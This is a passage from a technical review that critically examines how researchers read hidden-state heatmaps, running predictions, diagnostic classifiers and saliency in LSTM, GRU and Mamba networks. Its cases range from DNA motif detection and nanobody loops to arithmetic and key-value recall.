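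All four methods find the motif when one is present. Without one, the activation map is bright in a region that has no bearing on the label and relatively dark in the last 20 letters. Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues suggest that the network then relies on broader cues further from the gene, which is possible because the letters there could differ statistically between the two classes. But random replacement gives little support to this idea, since replacing letters near the gene still harms the predictions most.

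A simpler explanation is that the prediction depends on whether the last 20 letters contain a motif, and they don't. The evidence is the lack of activity there, which appears as a dark area on the map. Random replacement can still detect this evidence because it sometimes creates a motif. Twelve random letters contain GGA or AGG, the shortest motifs on the list, about a quarter of the time.

The bright area may result from the colour scales, which differ between the panels, as the caption notes. Activity far from the gene could be similar in both classes but look bright only in the panel where no motif has stronger activity. A shared scale, or a map of the difference between the classes, would show whether this happened.

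The gradients also point to distant regions when there is no motif, but agreement between two methods should not be treated as confirmation. The gradients peak around the same three positions in plants and algae, and smaller peaks appear there even in sequences with a motif. This suggests that the peaks reflect a property of the network or of the data as a whole, rather than the use of particular biological signals.

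In the study's other task, distinguishing plants from algae, nobody knows in advance which parts of the sequence should contain the evidence. The activation map for algae is bright along almost the whole sequence, and Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues infer that 285 of the 300 letters may contribute. Random replacement partly supports this. Changing 8 or 12 letters had some effect throughout the algal sequences, but the effect was by far the largest near the gene. In plants, these changes had an effect only near the gene, although the activation map also has several peaks elsewhere.

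Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues then removed the last 30 letters, and the network's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. It classified 99.97% of the algal sequences and 99.63% of the plant sequences as algal. This confirms that the network depends on those 30 letters. The researchers also conclude that the rest of a plant sequence resembles an algal one, and they use this to propose hybrid sequences for genetic engineering. But the network may label nearly everything algal by default when its main evidence is missing.

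### Hidden states in two other recent studies

Bagordo, Trèves and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Disorder as the Hallmark of Nanobodies Antigen-Binding Loops*, use hidden states to argue that a network has learned a physical property. Nanobodies, small antibody fragments found in camels, llamas and sharks, attach to their targets with three flexible surface loops. The network, a bidirectional LSTM, labels each amino acid as part of one of the loops or the rest of the nanobody. On 121 nanobodies with known structures, its labels had 99.8% agreement with those of the scheme it was trained on.

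Bagordo and colleagues reduced the 128 hidden-state values for each amino acid to two and plotted each amino acid as a point, instead of drawing a heatmap. The three loops form separate clusters. Colouring the points by coupling energy, which measures how strongly an amino acid helps to hold the protein together, showed low values in these clusters. Colouring them by a standard measure of structural preference showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that the network's features reflect the loops' flexibility.

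Neither pattern is surprising, however. A single linear layer turns these hidden states into labels, so states that give nearly perfect labels must be separable by class. A separate calculation in the study also shows that the loops have low coupling energy. Any accurate network would therefore have clusters with low energy, whether or not its states contain information about energy. One could check for this information by testing whether the hidden states predict energy among amino acids with the same label.

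The researchers also moved the loops of two nanobodies to other positions in the sequence, making three versions of each. The network labelled new stretches instead of following the loops. These stretches were in areas similar to the original ones but had different lengths and boundaries. Bagordo and colleagues take the changed boundaries as evidence that the network had not memorised positions, and argue that LSTMs are not designed to do so. But an LSTM can keep track of position, as Karpathy and colleagues showed with units that track line length, and the result suggests that position or surrounding sequence matters a good deal here. The newly labelled stretches did still have lower coupling energy than the rest of the protein in structures predicted for the altered sequences, which supports Bagordo and colleagues' interpretation.

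*Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) keeps the grid of units and classes but replaces the activations with relevance scores. To compute these, the researchers pass the class score backwards through the network and divide it among the units. For each correctly classified recording, they sum the absolute scores over time and scale them to add up to 1, then average the results within each of three activities. This improves on raw activations, since a unit that the readout doesn't use no longer looks important merely because it is active. However, summing over time removes the position axis, so the map can't show which part of a movement mattered.

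Such maps still need a baseline. The paper reports that in one network of ten units, five units hold more than half of the total relevance and one holds 14%. The top five of ten always hold at least half, and an equal division would give each unit 10%, so these numbers are not evidence that the network relies on a few specialised units.

*L-VISP* (2026), a visual tool for predicting patients' symptoms, still displays an LSTM's raw hidden states. It shows them together with the model's performance and the true outcomes, so a user can at least see whether the prediction behind a plot was right. Outside medicine, *Comparative analysis of deep learning and tree-based models in power demand prediction* shows how loosely colours can be read. It treats bright areas as a sign of strong influence, but also treats extreme brightness or darkness in a region as a sign that features there have no influence,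 so a very bright patch could support either conclusion.

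## Studies that inspect units, trajectories and readouts

Language researchers have examined hidden states more closely than researchers in genetics or medicine have, partly because anyone can read a sentence and judge whether a unit's activity fits it. Most of their methods leave the input unchanged and add to the heatmap, for example with a running prediction or a search for similar activations in other sentences.

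### Single units

In a blog post from May 2015, Karpathy coloured Wikipedia source text by the activation of one unit at a time. One unit's activation was high inside web addresses and low elsewhere. Another's was high between the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second bracket. He picked four units he found interesting, and estimated that about 5% of units had learned something interpretable. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads much of its information over many units.

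Karpathy and colleagues published the best-known examples the following month. One cell's value started high on each line of text and fell slowly until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the conditions of "if" statements. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. The network had presumably learned the rule from short quotations and applied it to longer ones.

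The network's predictions provide some evidence that it uses such a cell, which coloured text alone doesn't show. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. Line breaks in their copy of *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them clearly better than the other model did. The LSTM therefore almost certainly tracks the distance from the last line break somewhere. The researchers did not switch off the line-length cell to test whether the predictions depend on it.

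Interpretable cells like these are exceptions. The best LSTM for *War and Peace* had three layers of 512 cells, so if 5% were interpretable, that would be about 77 of 1,536. A heatmap of the whole network would mostly show cells that nobody can interpret.

Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so carry-over is common in real networks. With a forget gate of 0.95, a cell still holds 36% of a value 20 steps later. No output gate was permanently open or closed, so the hidden-state and cell-state heatmaps of these networks differ in ways that change from step to step. Hupkes and colleagues found such gate statistics hard to interpret and then trained diagnostic classifiers, small models that predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states.

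The sentiment study by Li and colleagues, one of the two papers that made these heatmaps popular, plotted activations but measured each word's importance separately with gradient saliency, the derivative of the class score with respect to that word. The two kinds of plot can differ, as they would for the bright but irrelevant G in the DNA network.

### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

A unit that fits one sentence may do so by luck, as in the deepTarget heatmap. LSTMVis, the tool by Strobelt and colleagues, makes it easy to look for the same pattern in other sentences. It draws each unit as a line instead of a row of colours, because people judge position more accurately than colour. The search works as follows:

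1. The user selects a span of text, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3.
2. The tool lists the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the span. The user can also require them to be below it just before or just after.
3. The tool searches the data for other spans in which the same units are on. It ranks them by the number of shared units, and ties go to spans with fewer extra units.
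4. The user reads the top 50 matches and checks whether they share the property that the selected span was meant to illustrate.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which each digit gives the current nesting depth. They selected the start of a fourth-level bracket, and the matches were fourth-level phrases of various lengths. If the units had been tracking something else, such as the distance from the start of the text, the matches should have included other depths. They then used a network trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, which began with different words.

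The search can also confirm a wrong guess, because it shows only cases in which the units are on. Suppose a user thinks that some units mark noun phrases, when they actually mark the stretch from a word like "the" or "my" to its noun. All 50 matches would be noun phrases, so the guess would seem right. Phrases like "fresh bread", which have no such word, would be missing from the list, but the user would have no reason to notice. To find the mistake, the user would have to count how often the units are on across all noun phrases.

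In a related check outside the tool, Strobelt and colleagues computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection, and the two kinds formed separate groups. They say the tool itself "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis and only offers clues. The separate groups don't prove that training taught the network about phrases, because noun and verb phrases contain different words, and Tiňo and colleagues showed that untrained networks also group their states by recent input.

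The threshold also makes the search miss units that mark a pattern by falling to −0.9, since they never count as on. Reversing a unit's sign makes no difference to the network's predictions, so a search for high activations could easily miss half of the relevant units. It would have missed the two low units that signal atrial fibrillation in the heart-rhythm network.

With text and biological sequences, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from some for quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were easier to find with music. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved.

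A genetics researcher who used the tool found that one layer of his network used very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. These findings helped explain how the network was working, but they didn't show which letters of the DNA mattered. The other evidence about users comes from web logs, which recorded about 5,600 visitors to the site in its first week. Over 300 days, only about 10% of users tried the online demo, mostly with the data sets from the introductory video. The logs measure interest in the tool but don't show whether people drew correct conclusions from it.

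*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents RNNVis, a tool that starts from words instead of spans. It estimates each unit's expected response to a word, which is the average change in the unit's activation when the network reads that word. It then groups units that respond to similar words and shows the words as clouds. Because the response is an average, a unit's opposite responses to "good" alone and in "not good" can cancel out.

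### How far the state moves at each step

The change in a state is usually a better guide to the current input than the state itself. In the one-unit network with the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the state changes by 0, 1, −0.1, −0.09 and −0.081, so the input of 1 stands out much more clearly in the changes than in the states.

Garcia and colleagues plot the distance between h_(t−1) and h_t, the square root of the summed squared changes over all units. In one positive film review, the state moved especially far at "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating". These words could plausibly affect a sentiment classifier's output, but the distance weights all units equally, including those that the readout does not use. For the DNA fragment ACTGGC, the distances are 0, 0.76, 1.04, 1.06, 0.23 and 1.38. The largest step is at the final C, which has no effect on the score for "contains a T".

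Garcia and colleagues point out that early inputs also tend to move the hidden state further because the network has read little before them. A plot averaged over many sequences may therefore begin with large steps whatever the first words are.

Their tool also draws the path of the hidden state on a flat map using t-SNE, which tries to place similar states near each other but does not preserve distances. In one example from Garcia and colleagues, a line on the map looks like a large jump, although the state moved further at a different step. The bar chart of distances is more reliable for judging the size of a step.

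### How long a state keeps an input

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured how strongly a state still depends on a word read several steps earlier. They took the derivative of every value in the LSTM's cell state with respect to every value in the earlier word's vector. Averaged over all positions t, this gives one matrix for each delay τ:

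G_τ = average of ∂c_t / ∂x_(t−τ)

In the one-unit network, the corresponding derivative is 0.9^τ, which is 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after 20. A real LSTM has a matrix of these derivatives for each delay, so the researchers used singular value decomposition. This finds the directions in which a change to the word vector affects the state most, and gives the strength of each effect as a singular value.

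Their network used 64-dimensional word vectors and 256 cells to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. The singular values fell sharply over about the first five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The memory also became more selective. At a delay of 29 words, the largest singular value made up 16% of the total, compared with 1.6% if all 64 were equal. A cell-state heatmap of this network would therefore be blurred over at least several words, with a faint trace of much older ones.

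Verwimp and colleagues found that pronouns had the strongest effect on the cell state just after the network read them, with a largest singular value of 1.95. Nouns followed at 1.66 and verbs at 1.65, while adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions were lowest at 1.44. They explain this ranking by saying that nouns and pronouns matter most for grammar and meaning. But when they gave the network word vectors trained separately on a larger collection, nouns dropped from second place to last and adverbs rose to second. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on the word vectors, so one network's ranking is weak evidence about which words matter in general.

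The paper's conclusion also overstates one result. It states that the network retains the difference between singular and plural slightly better than the difference between common and proper nouns. For the network with jointly trained word vectors, this was true only at the current word, and the order was reversed at longer delays.

State gradients can also underestimate memory. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel when averaged. And if a cell locks at a fixed value, like the quotation cell, a slight change to the vector for the opening quotation mark would hardly alter that value. The derivative would then be close to zero even while the cell holds information about the mark. Because the method measures effects only up to the cell state, it also can't show whether the readout uses the information a cell holds.

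### Colouring each step by the running prediction

Garcia and colleagues colour every word by the class that the network would predict if the text ended there, like the running predictions in the heart-rhythm thesis. These plots show when the prediction changes, which is often different from which input caused it. For the DNA fragment, the running score and the true effect of each letter are:

| Letter | Score if the sequence ended here | Change from the previous step | Drop in the final score if the letter is blanked |
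|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.96 | +0.96 | 0.56 |
| G | 0.75 | −0.22 | 0 |
| G | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0 |
| C | 0.56 | −0.07 | 0 |

The changes add up to the final score of 0.56. But unit 1 loses part of its value at each step whatever letters come next, and this loss makes the last three letters appear to count against a T.

The method is even less informative when two inputs work together. In the earlier letter-matching example, the running prediction can't settle until position 10, so the plot would attribute the prediction entirely to the second letter. Similarly, a network's prediction might stay neutral at "not" and turn negative at "good". A reader would then conclude that the network had learned "good" as a negative word.

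Garcia and colleagues tried their tool on a film-review classifier with 100 LSTM units and 85% accuracy. In one review, the running prediction jumped to strongly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson. They take this as a sign of bias, since nothing earlier in the sentence was positive. The explanation is reasonable, and replacing the name with another would test it. The network still classified the review as negative in the end.

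The plots are better at showing how much of a text the network needs for a prediction. For one financial news article, the network's prediction didn't clearly favor any of five topics until step 15, and it hardly changed after step 20. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the text up to step 20 contained enough information for the decision. This follows from the method, because the network would have given the same answer if the article had ended at that step. Words before step 15 may also have contributed to the prediction.

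A running prediction also applies the readout to states that may never have occurred in training. A network trained on complete reviews has not been trained to classify the first three words of one, so its first few colours may mean little. If the readout averages the hidden states, the running score should use the average of the states so far. In a bidirectional network, the backward half has to be rerun on each shortened text.

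One can also train a new readout for states that the original readout doesn't use. In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) trained a separate linear readout to predict the next word from each of the 17 kinds of vector in a two-layer LSTM, including its gates and cell states. The readout from the final layer's hidden state reached a perplexity of 70, close to the network's own 66.5. The readout from the same layer's cell state had a perplexity several orders of magnitude higher.

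The researchers explain that the cell state stores information for later steps and that the output gate selects what is relevant now. The gate surely matters, but it can't fully explain such a bad result. Guessing uniformly among the 14,787 words would give a perplexity of 14,787. If the cell-state readout was several orders of magnitude worse than the others, it probably did worse than this guess, which suggests that the readout wasn't trained successfully. In any case, a cell-state heatmap can be easy to read and still be a poor guide to the current prediction.

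### DeepSeer and its user study

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines running predictions with a simplified map of the network. To build the map, it collects the hidden states from the training data, reduces their dimensions and sorts them into groups, with 40 groups in the networks for the user study. The tool shows a text as a path from group to group and labels each group with words and phrases that often lead to it. On three tasks, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original network for 99%, 97% and 85% of test texts. High agreement was easier to reach on the task with 99%, because 92% of its training comments belong to one class.

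An example in the paper shows how a running prediction can lead to the wrong word. A network that detects toxic comments misses one that contains the insult "ugly head". The running prediction turns negative at the insult and back to positive at "quarters". Of the 28 training comments that contain "quarters", 27 are positive. The paper concludes that the network may have learned a false link between this word and the positive class. But 92% of all comments are positive, so about 26 of the 28 would be expected to be positive anyway. For a word unrelated to the class that appears in 28 comments, at least 27 would be positive about a third of the time.

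The paper's other explanation, that the network quickly forgets the insult, fits the evidence better. If the memory was fading, the prediction might have changed at whatever word came next. Replacing "quarters" with another word would help distinguish the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled user study, while Garcia and colleagues demonstrated their tool only through examples. The participants were 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that estimates the importance of each word with a simpler model. They had 30 minutes to explore a network and then 10 minutes to explain five of its errors:

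| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, total for the group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for errors, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |

DeepSeer users rated the work as more mentally demanding, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 4, but they took about the same time. All 14 found the running predictions useful, and 11 found the map of states useful.

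These differences are large, but the study's definition of a correct explanation favours DeepSeer. Two of the researchers decided what had caused each error by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data. DeepSeer users saw much the same evidence, whereas LIME users did not see the hidden states. The results show that DeepSeer helps people reach its designers' conclusions, but not that those conclusions were right, because the researchers did not remove the words they had blamed to see whether the errors disappeared.

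The study also doesn't compare DeepSeer with LSTMVis and RNNVis, two older tools for recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues tried to include them but could not run them on their networks, because both tools depend on outdated software.

### Reading words from Mamba's state

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies a similar idea to Mamba language models, comparing what can be read from the two places where they carry information. The recurrent state passes from one position to the next, and the residual stream, a vector at each position, passes from layer to layer.

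Their method, the Jacobian lens, computes the derivative of the final layer's vectors with respect to the recurrent state and averages it over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying a state s by J estimates what the state will contribute to the final layer at the current position and later ones. The model's own output layer then turns J s into a ranking of words. The researchers fitted a second matrix for the residual stream in the same way. Neither matrix is trained on labelled concepts, unlike a diagnostic classifier.

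They tested it on six kinds of task with a known intermediate concept that is not the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the concept's best rank in any layer. For Mamba-2, five of the tasks gave these scores:

| Task | Recurrent state | Residual stream | Both | Residual stream plus scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
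| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

On the sixth task, multilingual questions, the state scored 0.615 and the residual stream about 0.36. Adding the two beat the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks in all four Mamba models.

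The last column is a control in which Wang and Reid shuffled the coordinates of the state before applying the lens. The shuffled state still improved on the residual stream alone in four of the five rows, so part of the gain from adding the state does not come from its content. The shuffled state is therefore the fairer baseline. The real state's gain over it is still large for order of operations and typo correction, but shrinks to 0.022 for poetry.

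A concept can remain in the recurrent state long after the words that introduced it. In one example, the prompt is about which country borders the northern edge of the US state where the Space Needle is located. In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it falls out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returns at the last word. Someone who looked at the recurrent state only during "northern border" might attribute "Seattle" to those words, even though it had been there since "Needle".

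This doesn't happen with every concept. When a question about the emerald birthstone required the month of May, the word "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the state, but the model still answered correctly.

Wang and Reid also had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Late in the list, the average was 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. Counting only a few of Mamba-1's layers lowered its average to 0.3, so failing to find a word in one layer is poor evidence that the model has forgotten it.

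Finding a concept in the state does not prove that the model uses it. When the researchers swapped one concept for another in both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2, the model gave the corresponding new answer to only 7 of 90 two-step questions. This leaves open whether the model uses the concept, because it had answered 25 of the questions correctly before the swap, and a different kind of edit might work better.

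### Bright backgrounds in vision Mamba

Vision versions of Mamba divide an image into small patches and read them as a sequence. Their activation maps can be bright on patches of plain background. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, found more of this background noise in Mamba than in a transformer. Their maps show how similar each patch's vector is to that of the class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image.

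The researchers scored the maps against outlines of the objects. The score is the probability that a random object patch is brighter than a random background patch, so 0.5 is chance. In Mamba's early layers, the score was below 0.5, so the background was generally brighter than the object. The score rose in deeper layers. For their main comparisons, the researchers replaced every score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score. A map that highlights only the background and a map that highlights only the object then both get a perfect 1, so these comparisons measure how well a map separates the two, regardless of which is brighter.

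Bright background patches are commonly explained as places where the network stores information about the whole image, since their own content is of little use. A variant called Mamba-Reg provides separate positions for this information by inserting register tokens, which have no image content, at regular intervals among the patches. Yang and colleagues report that registers remove the outliers and make the maps cleaner. Of the 12 registers, those near the middle of the sequence produced the clearest maps.

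The cleaner maps came with almost no change in performance. In Yang and colleagues' training setup, the larger model's accuracy was 78.3% without the extra registers and 78.5% with them. Models trained without labels also had clearer maps than models trained with labels.

A bright background patch may therefore mark a stored vector that matters to the prediction, even if the sky at that position doesn't. If the network stores information about a boat in the vector for a patch of sky, erasing that vector could change the prediction, while repainting the sky might have no effect. Comparing the map with an object's outline doesn't reliably show what the network uses either. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map of what it relied on would score badly against the boat's outline.

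## Controlled experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers who design a task themselves know which inputs determine the answer, so they can check a map more strictly than by comparing it with an object's outline. Sometimes they also know which intermediate results a network has to compute.

### A network that solves sums

Hupkes and colleagues trained GRUs on sums such as (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)). The network reads one symbol at a time, which can be a whole number from −10 to 10, a plus, a minus or a bracket. After the last symbol, a linear readout computes the answer, here 12, from the 15 hidden units. The training sums had one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test sums had up to nine, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets. Most of the 20 GRUs performed well on new sums, and their errors grew slowly with length.

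There are two obvious ways to solve such a sum while reading it from left to right. The recursive strategy is to work out the contents of each pair of brackets separately. When a bracket opens, the solver stores the result so far and the operator in front of the bracket, then starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, the solver combines the two results.

The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. For this it needs to know the mode, which is plus or minus depending on the operator before the number and on any minus signs outside its brackets. It saves the mode when a bracket opens and restores it when the bracket closes. For the example, the two strategies go through these values:

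| Symbol | Recursive result | Running total | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | + |
| − | 8 | 8 | − |
| ( | 0 | 8 | − |
| ( | 0 | 8 | − |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | − |
| − | 5 | 3 | + |
| 7 | −2 | 10 | + |
| ) | −2 | 10 | − |
| − | −2 | 10 | + |
| 2 | −4 | 12 | + |
| ) | 12 | 12 | − |
| ) | 12 | 12 | + |

At the 7, the recursive result is 5 − 7 = −2. The running total is 10, because the minus sign outside the brackets turns "− 7" into "+ 7".

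Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations of their best GRU on three sums, with the mode printed beside each symbol. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the mode went from plus to minus. The tenth might have marked how far a minus sign reaches. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs but also to do other things.

The heatmap included the readout weights under the activations, which few heatmaps do. The first unit had a negative weight, and the twelfth had almost none. The twelfth unit can still matter, because a unit that stores the mode doesn't need a readout weight. The mode isn't part of the answer and only determines how the network processes the next number. A class activation map would therefore miss such a unit.

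The researchers treated the plots only as a source of clues. Nobody can inspect thousands of sums by eye, and the plots don't give numbers to compare. The plots also work best for quantities that a single unit stores. If the running total is spread over all 15 units, no row of the heatmap will look like the total.

### Diagnostic classifiers

The researchers therefore tested each strategy with diagnostic classifiers. They listed the values the strategy would produce at every step, as in the table, and trained a linear model to predict these values from the hidden states. The GRU stayed fixed. If the network follows a strategy, its states should contain the values the strategy needs.

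The running total fitted much better than the recursive result. Over 5,000 sums with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive result. Even a network that only kept a running total would partly match the recursive values, because the two strategies always agree at the end of a sum and often at the beginning. A linear model could also predict the mode with 98% to 100% accuracy for sums of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

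The fit was imperfect, because the values read from the network changed a little at every symbol, whereas the running total should stay the same at brackets and operators. The diagnostic classifiers also did badly on right-branching sums, such as (5 − (3 − (2 − 1))), and the GRUs themselves did much worse on these than on left-branching ones, such as (((5 − 3) − 2) − 1). Hupkes and colleagues point out that the cumulative strategy predicts the opposite. In a right-branching sum all the brackets close at the end, so the saved modes are never needed.

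One possible reason is that a network could solve a left-branching sum without using the brackets, because the sign of each number is the operator in front of it. In a right-branching sum, every earlier minus sign affects the numbers that follow. A network that relies too much on the nearest operator would do well on left-branching sums and badly on right-branching ones.

The standard objection to diagnostic classifiers is that they show what information a state contains, which may differ from what the network uses. In the DNA network described earlier, a linear model could read from unit 2 whether the last letter was a G or a C, yet the score for "contains a T" does not depend on that unit. Hupkes and colleagues reply in part that their readout is linear, so a linear diagnostic classifier finds only information in a form the readout could use directly. They warn that analyzing the gates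 would require a more complex classifier, which might infer features that the network never uses.

The reply makes the result more convincing, but the network may still not use information that its readout could use. The argument is strongest at the last symbol, where the running total is the answer and the readout has to extract it. For earlier symbols, one could test this by changing the state partway through a sum so that the diagnostic classifier's output rises by 3, then checking whether the network's final answer also rises by 3.

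Even if the network uses the running total, a heatmap of its states would be a poor guide to individual inputs. When the network reads the 7, its state mainly has to represent a total of 10 and a mode of plus, both of which depend on everything it has read so far.

### Stored pairs in Mamba

A plot of the state in Mamba, the state-space model described earlier, can fail to show information that the network demonstrably uses. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained models to remember pairs of symbols. The model reads a list such as A 6 B 3 C 7, in which the letters are keys and the digits are values. When a key such as B appears again, the model has to give its value, 3.

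To find out how this works, the researchers removed the gates and most other parts of Mamba until only a simple linear version was left. It still solved the task, in four steps:

1. A short convolution joins each symbol to the one before it, so the model has both A and 6 when it reads the 6.
2. The model turns the key into a vector k and the value into a vector v. It multiplies every coordinate of v by every coordinate of k and adds the resulting matrix, v kᵀ, to its state H.
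3. When a key appears as a question, the model multiplies H by that key's vector. The vectors of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so the other pairs almost vanish and the result is close to the right v.
4. The output layer turns this vector into a score for each symbol.

A small example shows why the state is hard to read. Let the key vectors be (0.6, 0.8) for A and (0.8, −0.6) for B, and the value vectors (1, 0) for 6 and (0, 1) for 3. After the list A 6 B 3, the state and the answers it gives are:

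| Value | State, column 1 | State, column 2 | Score if asked for A | Score if asked for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The four numbers in the state have no obvious pattern, but the scores show the two pairs. After the list A 3 B 6, the state has the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The state's norm is 1.41 for both lists, so a heatmap of the norm could not distinguish them, even though they lead to opposite answers.

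Koren and colleagues calculated the same kind of table for trained models. They multiplied the state on one side by the vectors the model computes for each possible question, and on the other by the weights that turn its output into symbols. Each entry is the score a value would get if a certain key came next. The tables closely resembled the list of stored pairs, although the raw states looked random.

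Training may produce any rotated version of the same linear network, so the researchers could not take the key vectors from a single weight matrix. Instead, they multiplied together all the weights between the input symbols and the state, because a rotation cancels out of that product. Like a class activation map, the projection works because it includes the readout.

The state has a limited capacity. A model with fewer dimensions than symbols can't make all its vectors exactly perpendicular, so every stored pair adds a little noise to the answers for the others. For a single question, Koren and colleagues derive the approximate chance of a correct answer:

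p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, F is the number of pairs, V is the number of symbols, and D and N are the dimensions of the value and key vectors. With 1,024 symbols, 16 pairs, D = 32 and N = 16, the formula predicts an accuracy of 61%. Doubling both dimensions raises the predicted accuracy to over 99%. The accuracy of trained simplified models closely matched the formula's predictions.

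The model stores A and 6 together when it reads the 6, so the information about A becomes useful one position after the A. Removing the convolution made recall fail completely.

A heatmap of this state would also tend to brighten from left to right. In the researchers' hand-designed version, every symbol adds a matrix of similar size to the state, even filler symbols irrelevant to any question, and nothing is erased. Since these matrices are nearly perpendicular, the state's norm grows roughly with the square root of the number of symbols, so it would be about eight times as large after 64 symbols as after one. Trained models store information more selectively, so the effect should be weaker in them.

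The projection applies to the simplified model. Accuracy in the full Mamba follows a similar curve once the researchers adjust a constant, which suggests that it stores pairs in a similar way but doesn't prove it. The simplified model still shows that a raw heatmap with no pattern is no evidence that the state is empty.

### Gradients that fade with distance

Gradient saliency includes the readout automatically, but in recurrent networks the gradient with respect to an early input can shrink to almost nothing, even if the prediction depends on that input.

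Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive this for an LSTM. If S is the class score and T is the last step, the saliency of input x_t is

|∂S/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) · … · ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t|

Each step between the input and the end adds one factor. The researchers argue that the terms containing recurrent weights vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of those weights is below 1. What remains of each factor is approximately

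o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t)) ⊙ f_t

where o_t is the output gate, f_t the forget gate and c_t the cell state. All three parts are at most 1, so their product shrinks with distance. With f_t = 0.95, o_t = 0.8 and c_t = 0.5, each factor is 0.60, and after 30 steps only 0.0000002 of the gradient is left.

This approximation greatly overstates the fading. An LSTM also passes information directly from one cell state to the next, without applying the output gate or the tanh at every step. Along that path, the derivative is the product of the forget gates, as in the unrolled formula of Levy and colleagues, and the output gate and tanh apply only once, at the end. After 30 steps, a forget gate of 0.95 leaves 21% of the gradient, one of 0.99 leaves 74%, and one of 0.5 leaves about a billionth. The researchers' conclusion that saliency depends on the forget gate is still right, but an LSTM with high forget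 gates need not have the problem.

### Planted boxes at early, middle and late steps

To test for fading, Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features. In one class they added 1 to a block of values, and in the other they subtracted 1 from it. The block, or box, covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a bidirectional one, with an LSTM that applies attention to its hidden states, and with their own design, input-cell attention. The match between saliency and the planted box is a weighted Jaccard score, where higher is better:

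| Network | Early: accuracy | Early: match | Middle: accuracy | Middle: match | Late: accuracy | Late: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% | 0.000 | 53.2% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.013 |
| LSTM with attention over states | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% | 0.103 | 100% | 0.124 | 100% | 0.110 |

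The early box is weak evidence of fading, although it looks like the clearest case. The ordinary LSTM correctly classified only 53.4% of the series with an early box, barely better than guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so a map that leaves the box dark is correct.

The middle box is much better evidence, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and so must have used the box, yet the match was 0.000. The match was also 0.000 on three further data sets, which used either boxes whose position varied between series or sets of three smaller boxes, but there the LSTM's accuracy was only between 49% and 52%. Of the LSTM's five scores of zero, only the one for the middle box comes from a network that had learned the task.

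The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is surprising, because its backward half reads that box last and should retain it well. The classifier may have taken the states of both directions at step 100, where the backward half has read only one input. That would explain why the network succeeded only with the late box, and it would make the result weak evidence about bidirectional networks with the usual readout.

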